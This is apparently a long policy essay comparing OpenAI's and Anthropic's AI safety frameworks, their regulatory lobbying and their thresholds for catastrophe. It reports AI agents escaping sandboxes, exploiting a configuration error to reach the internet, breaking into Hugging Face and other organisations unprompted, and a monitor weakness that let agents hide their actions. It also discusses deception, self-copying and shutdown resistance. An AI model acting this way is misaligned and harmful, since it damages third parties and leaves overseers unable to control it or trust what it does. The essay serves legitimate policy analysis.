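Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of less than a week. OpenAI did not say so publicly until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). When Politico published Altman's interview on 4 October, readers had good reason to think that OpenAI's most advanced training was still on hold. A company does not need to announce every training run, but OpenAI had announced the pause and the condition for ending it. For three weeks, nobody outside the company knew to ask whether it had met that condition.

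OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had cut frontier training off from the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed.

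That work was useful and can be done in a short pause, but it was mostly about containment. Reuters reports that OpenAI had paused after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Engineers can correct a configuration in an afternoon. Learning why a model takes such opportunities, and training it not to, is alignment research, for which Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Both of OpenAI's pauses also came after something had gone wrong. The safety cases Altman described on 13 September are supposed to come before a run, so they are closer to pacing as Amodei means it.

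In mid-November, about ten weeks after Astra's debut, OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked the new Astra second among the models it had compared. A week later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman's statements had meanwhile gone further than those he made in September. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

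### What would count as slowing

Altman defined pacing as moving more slowly than would otherwise be possible. By that definition, AI could improve faster every year even while OpenAI paced itself. Suppose its best model gained 5 points on some test last autumn, would gain 10 this autumn at full speed, and gains 8 because of safety work. An outsider would see progress accelerating, and Altman could still truthfully say he had slowed it down. To check his statement, someone would need to know how fast OpenAI could have moved, which is hard even for OpenAI to estimate.

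Release dates are a poor measure of how fast a company is training models. A company could train faster than ever without releasing the results, or stop training and keep releasing models it had already finished. The November releases therefore suggest that OpenAI had not slowed its supply of new products, but they are much weaker evidence about its training. Mills's sources said that both OpenAI and Anthropic already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

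Monthly figures for the computing power a company devotes to frontier training would be more informative, as would its best internal model's scores on the same tests at regular intervals. But better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same computing power, and a model that cheats can make its test scores unreliable. A record of the training runs that a safety case had delayed, changed or prevented would also help. If OpenAI wrote twenty safety cases and every run began on schedule, the requirement would probably be a formality.

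The companies hold all of this information, though outsiders sometimes notice a problem without their help. Condon reports that Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. But outsiders still can't see how quickly the next model is improving.

Temporary access helps, but only to a limited extent. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that neither organisation had verified the repairs. Permanent evaluators could have checked them, and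 could also have told the public on 1 October that training had resumed. Altman promised permanent access in September. It is much easier to establish whether OpenAI has provided it than whether the company is moving more slowly than it might have done.

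## How OpenAI and Anthropic differ on regulation

When Altman described "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies were already asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. In their policy papers, they agree on most of what a frontier developer should have to publish and report. They differ more on who may stop a dangerous model, who pays for the harm it causes, and whether states may go further than Congress. Anthropic's position on the power to stop a model was clearly the stricter one in June and November, but arguably not in October.

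### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first law of its kind in the United States. Its main duties fall on AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

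Under California's SB 53, according to the State Assembly's analysis, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But it does not require developers to pass any test or let anyone block a model. A company with a weak plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it.

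Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before Newsom signed it, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI had also fought an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, that would have required safety tests before some releases. OpenAI (2025) warned in August that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed up to comparable federal or European rules.

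Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, and The Next Web also says the company once opposed it. OpenAI supported the law only after Newsom signed it. In the letter, OpenAI asked for an exemption, not a veto, but the exemption would have made the law much less relevant to the company.

California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so it did not require OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development.

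OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face breach but would not cover a model that secretly copied itself to another of its developer's computers, which could be an early sign of the same problem.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found OpenAI's professed support for SB 53 "a little funny" after its conduct in 2025, but he welcomed the request because he thought it useful for OpenAI to tell policymakers that a model can be dangerous before its release. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, told Fortune that the extra monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would find it harder to pay for. OpenAI had made the same argument against state rules a year earlier. This concern mostly doesn't apply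 for now, because few start-ups earn enough to reach the $500 million threshold.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session, leaving itself little time. On 9 September it backed four other California bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists their subjects as independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, companion chatbots for children, and screening against biological threats.

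### What they asked Congress for

In May 2025, Altman told a Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful AI. OpenAI's position has since changed considerably. In June 2026, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal law based on state laws and a government-wide resilience plan. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. According to a summary Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate "the most capable frontier models".

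OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws, such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and Congress would eventually turn them into a national standard. That standard would include preemption, meaning federal law would override state law on the same subject.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of the blueprint, identified a problem with the timing. Preemption can take effect as soon as a law passes, but the blueprint also relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and would take years to develop. Until then, the state laws would be gone and the federal law would offer little in their place.

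By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for more, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such gates are useful only if someone can block a release, so OpenAI seems to have accepted a form of the approval that Altman had rejected the year before. The Next Web reports that Lehane also wanted a national law to include a way to pause development. Neither report explains who would order a pause, or on what evidence.

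Anthropic's framework, which accompanied Amodei's June essay on an aviation-style regulator, was more specific. Quartz (2026) reported that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial thresholds would keep small companies exempt even after cheaper computing let them train models above the computing threshold.

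According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, those developers would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no other financial ties to them. Anthropic also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could choose the most lenient one.

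The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of a draft they released in June as the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *US Federal* describes the draft as requiring published safety frameworks, incident reports to CAISI, and third-party audits. CAISI would license the auditors, and companies could not retaliate against whistleblowers.

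The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have overridden state law for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its preemption of state law was narrowed.

In September, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent safety reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senate negotiators were meanwhile drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It too would override state AI laws.

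### The White House accord of 29 September

With no federal law in place, the White House asked the companies for promises. Brockman for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic, along with executives from other technology companies, joined what Amodei calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tangermann reports that the accord commits the companies to establish protocols for independent assessment and to maintain internal controls. Amodei thought it also encouraged companies to accept something like his embedded evaluators.

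The accord is only "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger, but not a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar promises in July 2023, when they and five other companies told the Biden White House they would have outsiders test their models before release. Three years later, no federal law required such testing.

A public promise can sometimes become legally enforceable. If a company advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it, a regulator may be able to sue it for deceiving customers. Florida makes roughly this accusation against OpenAI over ChatGPT. But such a lawsuit depends on what the company told its customers, and it would come after the harm.

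OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the same terms in the accord, but they disagree about what the law should require when a company does not want to cooperate.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, twelve days after Altman's interview, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker in several ways than Anthropic's June framework.

The government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that these conditions were met, and that no other agency or official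 could suspend a model.

"Imminent" is the most restrictive word in that test. If a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the danger would exist from the day of release, but a judge might decide that it was not imminent until somebody started planning an attack. By then, an order would be almost useless if the developer had released the weights.

The court would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports Calvin's objection that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Judges might consider that harm anyway, since it would be the government's whole case, but Congress would be explicitly requiring them to consider only one of the two harms.

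Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would not need a licence and could certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Anthropic had proposed its rating and assignment system in June to prevent such competition.

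Anthropic's draft bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, including SB 53, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. The FRONTIER Act has similar preemption, but only Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim therefore argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft also would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

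Hashim did consider it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research, problems that the summer's breaches had made urgent.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a judge involved. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute about how the military could use Claude. After that, Anthropic may not want a single official to be able to switch off its product. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone. Both concerns are legitimate. Congress could have addressed them by letting an agency block a model immediately and giving the developer a quick appeal to a court.

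Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had only translated its June ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices that wanted to see them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like in law. Some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could write them as law. Cimino also conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

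The draft narrowed the gap that Altman had described, and on some points may have reversed it. OpenAI, which wanted lighter regulation, had endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits by licensed reviewers, while Anthropic, presumably the stricter company he had in mind, was circulating a bill that relied on unlicensed reviewers. OpenAI might have asked for similar concessions if it had written its own bill, since endorsing someone else's commits a company to less. But a reader comparing only the bills each company supported that October could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic favored lighter regulation than OpenAI did.

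Six weeks later, Amodei's essay of 30 November asked for a much stronger law that would also let the government stop training. Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may work on its successors, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. On state law, Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now wanted a federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If the rewritten bill follows the essay, OpenAI and Anthropic will again differ on blocking.

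### The positions rule by rule

The companies' records differ most clearly on liability. In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield frontier developers from liability for very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he wants careless companies to pay even if they have obeyed every AI law.

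The liability shield covered only disasters, so it would not have affected an ordinary scam victim. That makes OpenAI's support for it harder to reconcile with Altman's October remarks. He told Politico that the world should not accept catastrophic risks, but the bill would have reduced what OpenAI owed if one of its models caused a catastrophe.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
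| Published safety plans | Wants federal law to adopt the state rules that require them, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes | Wants them, plus a risk report every six months, The Decoder reports | Small, of degree |
| Incident reporting | Put it on its September list for Congress, Stanciuc reports | Wants serious incidents reported within 15 days, according to The Decoder | Mostly wording |
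| Outside testing | Wants CAISI to test the most capable models, as Mowshowitz notes, and backs the FRONTIER Act's audits, CBS News reports | Proposed assigned evaluators in June, The Decoder reports, but self-certified ones in October, as Hashim notes | Degree |
| Monitoring during development | Asked California to require it, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports | Wants risk assessments when training starts, and embedded evaluators, Stanton reports | Degree |
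| Power to block a release | Wants "gates" before release, according to Stanciuc, and a way to pause, The Next Web reports | Wanted a government power to block in June, Quartz reports, but only through a court in October, according to Stanciuc | Degree, and unsettled |
| Liability | Backed a shield for very large harms in Illinois, according to WIRED | Wants existing liability kept in full, as Mowshowitz reports | Principle |
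| Federal override of state law | Wants a national standard to replace state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology | Now wants a federal minimum that most state laws may exceed, Mowshowitz reports | Principle, but recent |

Some of the apparent differences are only in wording. For example, OpenAI asks for "capability-based" rules, while Anthropic bases its threshold on the amount of computing. But Anthropic chose computing because it is easy to measure, and its framework would eventually replace that threshold with one based on what models can do. Both companies want the strictest rules to apply only to the largest developers.

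The differences of degree could still matter a great deal. Under OpenAI's proposal to California, a developer would monitor its own models during training and report certain break-ins. Under Amodei's November plan, an outsider would sit in the developer's offices and the government could stop the training run. Amodei's plan would depend less, if at all, on the honesty of a company that wanted to hide a problem.

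The disagreement about preemption is partly about principle and partly about trust. Lehane argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the states were already converging on a common baseline. If they are, there is less need to override their laws, because a company could follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. OpenAI's worry makes more sense if state laws diverge. Anthropic's position looks principled in Amodei's essay, and he did campaign in 2025 against overriding state laws without a federal law to replace them. But his company's own draft, from only six weeks before he called for a floor, would have overridden SB 53 and its equivalents.

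Altman's phrase "a lot of daylight" is therefore accurate for liability and for the more ambitious parts of Amodei's November plan, which Altman had not seen. It is an exaggeration for safety plans and incident reports, where a company following one set of proposals could quite easily follow the other. In August and September OpenAI was mostly moving towards Anthropic's position, and the lighter regulation it favors applies mainly to ordinary misuse that Anthropic's rules would not cover either.

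Congress has not yet had to choose between the two companies' positions. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may resist it. Lehane also expected the new Congress to act.

### Political money

The companies and their leaders have also spent money on the politicians who will write these laws. OpenAI's president has given far more to these political campaigns than the company is known to have given, so his donations are easily mistaken for OpenAI's.

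In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It campaigns for a single national framework and against separate state laws. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and none of these donations came from OpenAI.

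In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI told its staff the same month that it did not plan to make similar gifts, according to CNN, though it had pledged $10 million in January to a California ballot measure on children's safety. All these sums date from before most of the midterm campaign, so they are not totals for the election.

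By these figures, the Brockmans gave more than twice as much as Anthropic, but half of their money went to Trump's super PAC, which has many purposes besides AI. The $25 million they gave to Leading the Future is more comparable to the $20 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action. A donation by a company's president does not prove what the company wants, but it gives legislators a reason to wonder, especially when that executive also signs agreements at the White House on the company's behalf.

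The two groups clashed over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote and sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against him. Public First Action's allies spent money to support him. OpenAI has since backed the New York law and wants Congress to use it as a national model.

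## Whether ordinary harm can be separated from catastrophe

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their strictest rules to apply only to catastrophic risks, which requires someone to distinguish those risks from ordinary ones. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's transcription, Altman accepts "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand" but not "the really catastrophic risk". His distinction combines three tests: how large the worst outcome is, whether people could undo it, and how well anyone understands how it might happen.

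The tests often give conflicting results. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. The harm was large, with losses in the billions of dollars, but it was soon understood and reversible. Engineers found the fault within hours, and nearly all the machines were working again within about a week. A thief who publishes one person's psychiatric records does far less harm, but nobody can make the records private again.

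A risk can look bounded because nobody understands it. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 because the gases did not burn or poison anyone. More than forty years passed before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

Altman did not say what to do when the tests give different results. If a risk must pass all three, he would have to reject most new frontier models, since their abilities surprise even their developers. If passing one is enough, he would have accepted chlorofluorocarbons. His remarks fit best with a rule based on the size of the possible harm, where understanding matters because nobody can put a limit on a harm they don't understand. That rule is sensible, but calling a harm "bounded" then partly means claiming that the developer understands it, and the developer may be wrong.

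### The 10% statement

On 11 September, about three weeks before Politico published its interview, Altman talked to Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief. In Sunil's paraphrase, Altman said he would find a 10% risk of AI killing people this decade unacceptable, and insisted that OpenAI had not taken that risk and would not.

Altman can hardly have meant "killing people" literally. Florida was already suing OpenAI partly over a shooting in which two people died, and any technology that a billion people use will play a part in some deaths within four years. The number probably came from an Anthropic researcher's prediction that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all of humanity by 2030. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026) traces that week's alarm to this prediction. So Altman was most likely rejecting a one-in-ten chance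 of human extinction, as almost everybody would.

Some of Altman's rivals think the chance is that high. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that Elon Musk estimates the probability of doom at 10% to 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%. If either man is right, the industry is already running a risk that Altman calls unacceptable. Altman could still be telling the truth about OpenAI, because those estimates cover every company's work. If five companies each ran a separate 2% risk, the total would be almost 10%, yet each could truthfully say it had never taken a 10% risk.

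The reported statement does not specify what level of risk Altman would accept, which could be 5% or one in a million. Twelve days later, he seemed to settle the matter at the UN Security Council. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reports that he argued there that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders of both companies warned about humans losing control of AI systems.

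According to Stanciuc, Altman again asked companies to make a strong case, before training a model, that it will stay under human control. He was not proposing that OpenAI stop training frontier models, though his UN statement would require that if taken literally, because nobody can show that the risk is zero. Asking for a strong case rather than a numerical limit on risk is reasonable, since nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of extinction. But two experts could agree that a case must be strong and still disagree about whether OpenAI has one.

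Aviation regulators require that any failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate that rate from how often pumps, sensors and cables fail. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a model's tendency to deceive the people testing it.

### Where the two companies draw the line

OpenAI draws the line between ordinary harm and catastrophe in two very different places. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy for its most dangerous models, concerns "severe harm", defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

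Many disasters would fall between OpenAI's legal line and the higher line in its own policy. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. That is ten times the legal line but far below the policy's.

Altman has not said which threshold he means by "catastrophic". If he means the lower one, regulators should act firmly to prevent another NotPetya, which is hard to reconcile with his refusal to give up broad access in exchange for a guarantee of no major hacks. If he means the higher one, he is asking the world to accept an occasional hack that costs $50 billion.

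Anthropic describes catastrophe on about the same scale as OpenAI's higher threshold for harm. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The companies differ more in which abilities they watch for. Both set thresholds for what a model can do, because a company that waited for the harm to occur would be too late to prevent it. The table compares OpenAI's framework with the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026.

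| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "High": helps a novice make a known threat. "Critical": helps an expert create a dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Lower: helps people with basic technical training make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Upper: helps a skilled team make one far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Hacking | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | No separate threshold |
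| AI research | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. "Critical": progress five times as fast as in 2024, kept up for several months | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year |
| Loss of control | Partly under AI research; deception and self-copying are still under study | Enough access and independence to commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
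| What crossing triggers | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Stronger safeguards for some thresholds, and a published argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is probably easier to reach than OpenAI's, since it requires a doubling rather than a fivefold increase, although the two companies measure from different periods. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

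OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track resemble Altman's three tests. A tracked risk must be severe, which matches his test of size, and its harm must be immediate or beyond any feasible remedy, which roughly matches his test of reversibility. OpenAI also requires that someone can describe how the harm would happen and measure the AI ability that would cause it. Altman told Politico to accept the risks that people understand, but OpenAI's rules set firm thresholds for those risks and put risks that nobody can yet measure on a research list with looser requirements.

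The research list includes a model's ability to hide what it can do during a test, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine the safeguards around it. These abilities are the main elements of a loss of control, the one catastrophe that Altman named in October. OpenAI does address them, since a model that crosses a threshold for biology or hacking also needs a report on the safeguards against its own misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds three tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI describes most of this scale as "exploratory". In the top tier, monitoring a model and its written reasoning can no longer reliably reveal whether it is evading control, so a developer would find it very difficult to establish by monitoring that a model had reached that tier.

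In September, Altman described "two ways AI progress could go very badly", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*. The second is the concentration of power, and OpenAI's framework has no threshold for it. A company or a government could use AI to entrench itself without injuring thousands of people or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not cover that.

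### What happened when Astra crossed a threshold

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's framework. If a model has Critical hacking abilities, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had those abilities, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra did. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

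In between, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the work that did. This is compatible with the framework, but it shows that a "halt" is a weak commitment. The halt ends when OpenAI has written a standard, and it decides for itself whether the standard is good enough. An internal group of senior staff advises on the safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

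In OpenAI's tests that tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past separate filters and account monitoring. OpenAI judged that these safeguards together "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had complained that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice, and the word "sufficiently" does not specify one.

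OpenAI took an important precaution by tightening its controls when it could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had it. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have spent those weeks training a dangerous model under the old rules.

Both companies' policies also take rivals' actions into account. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. TIME reported that the February 2026 rewrite replaced this promise with a delay that applies only if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

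One argument for such clauses is that withholding a model protects few people if criminals can already use a rival's equally dangerous one. This argument is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds a second danger. The clauses are also hard to reconcile with Altman's claim at the UN that being in a race doesn't justify rash decisions.

The thresholds may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A company learns things in three years that should affect its rules, but it also has the strongest reason to loosen a threshold when a valuable product reaches it, so outsiders will need to compare the old thresholds with the new ones. Inside the company,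 this work would fall to the preparedness team, whose status is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and that OpenAI says it remains.

### Two ways to lose a billion dollars

Suppose criminals use AI to break into 10,000 small businesses in a year, and each break-in costs $100,000, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an AI disaster that costs $1 trillion. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives an expected cost of $1 billion a year, the same as the break-ins.

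Altman would presumably accept the break-ins but not the disaster. There are good reasons for this, though someone who cared only about expected harm would call it inconsistent.

Experience matters most. An insurer that covers the 10,000 businesses can see which ones the criminals chose, how they got in and which precautions worked. If the break-ins are independent of one another, chance alone will usually move the yearly total by only about 100 in either direction. If the total falls to 9,000 after a new defence comes into use, the defence is very probably working, and the insurer can charge less to businesses that adopt it.

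An insurer can't estimate the risk of an AI disaster by counting past ones, because there are none. If the yearly risk is one in a thousand, the chance of a year without a disaster is 99.9%, and if the risk is ten times greater, the chance is still 99%. One year without a disaster is therefore almost no evidence about which figure is right. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk is no more than one in a thousand, people would have to observe about 3,000 years without a disaster, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

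The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the risk per flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%, so the record was compatible with both estimates. For the same reason, Altman's remark in September that all had gone well so far is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

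OpenAI concedes this point in a footnote to its framework. It writes that experience with released models is an important guide to existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards even though they have never happened.

Small losses are also easier to recover from. A business that loses $100,000 can claim on its insurance, because thousands of businesses without such losses have also paid premiums. A trillion-dollar loss would exceed the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The United States could still recover from it, since it is only about 3% of what the country produces in a year. The disasters Altman and Amodei discuss would be much worse, and a dollar figure makes little sense for human extinction.

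The distinction is therefore sound, but people can misapply it in two ways. One is to ignore ordinary harm because each case is small. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, most of which had nothing to do with AI. That is more than NotPetya cost, but OpenAI's legal threshold of $1 billion applies only to a single incident, so losses from separate scams can't be added together to reach it.

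The other is to assume that small harms stay separate. The 10,000 break-ins are manageable partly because they happen at different times and in different ways. If thousands of criminals, or thousands of copies of one model, exploited the same flaw on the same afternoon, the repair companies would be overwhelmed and each victim would lose far more than $100,000. The botnet Amodei fears would be such an event, made up of individually ordinary hacks.

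Altman's defenders can reply that there would usually be some warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this argument about models that a company runs on its own computers. Small-scale misuse would probably happen first, and the company would notice and could then withdraw the model. This is a good argument about misuse by customers, who mostly need the company's service to do harm. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, or to one that acts without a customer.

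### The break-ins at Hugging Face, in Australia and at Anthropic

In the break-ins that the companies disclosed in 2026, nobody had asked the models to attack the organisations affected. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health-statistics portal, and Anthropic found four intrusions by its models.

All six are small enough to fall on the tolerable side of either company's line. Nobody has reported an injury from any of them, or losses near $1 billion. Most of the damage was probably reversible, since an organisation can close the way in, replace its passwords and rebuild the affected machines. Private information is the exception, because its owner can't be sure that every copy is gone.

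The breaches do much worse on whether the companies understood the risk. OpenAI did not foresee that the agents in its July test would find a way to work together. Altman told Fortune that the breach was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, which suggests the company had not already understood the risk. Axios reported that Anthropic said it had discovered evidence of its own breaches after OpenAI's disclosure, so it probably had not recognised them when they happened.

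Each incident was also a small failure of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, and any autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it. The agents at Hugging Face met at least the first description. The same event was therefore both a limited hack, which Altman thinks the world should accept, and a minor loss of control. He says the world should not accept "a serious loss of control", so his distinction depends on what counts as "serious".

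It is uncertain why these incidents were minor. If the agents stopped at Hugging Face because they were pursuing only a better test score, a more capable model with the same aim might also stop there. But if they stopped because they couldn't go further, a more capable model would go further. We can't tell which explanation is right from the amount of damage, because it is the same in both cases. METR's account of agents that risked their own scores to help the group suggests that pursuing a higher score was not the whole explanation.

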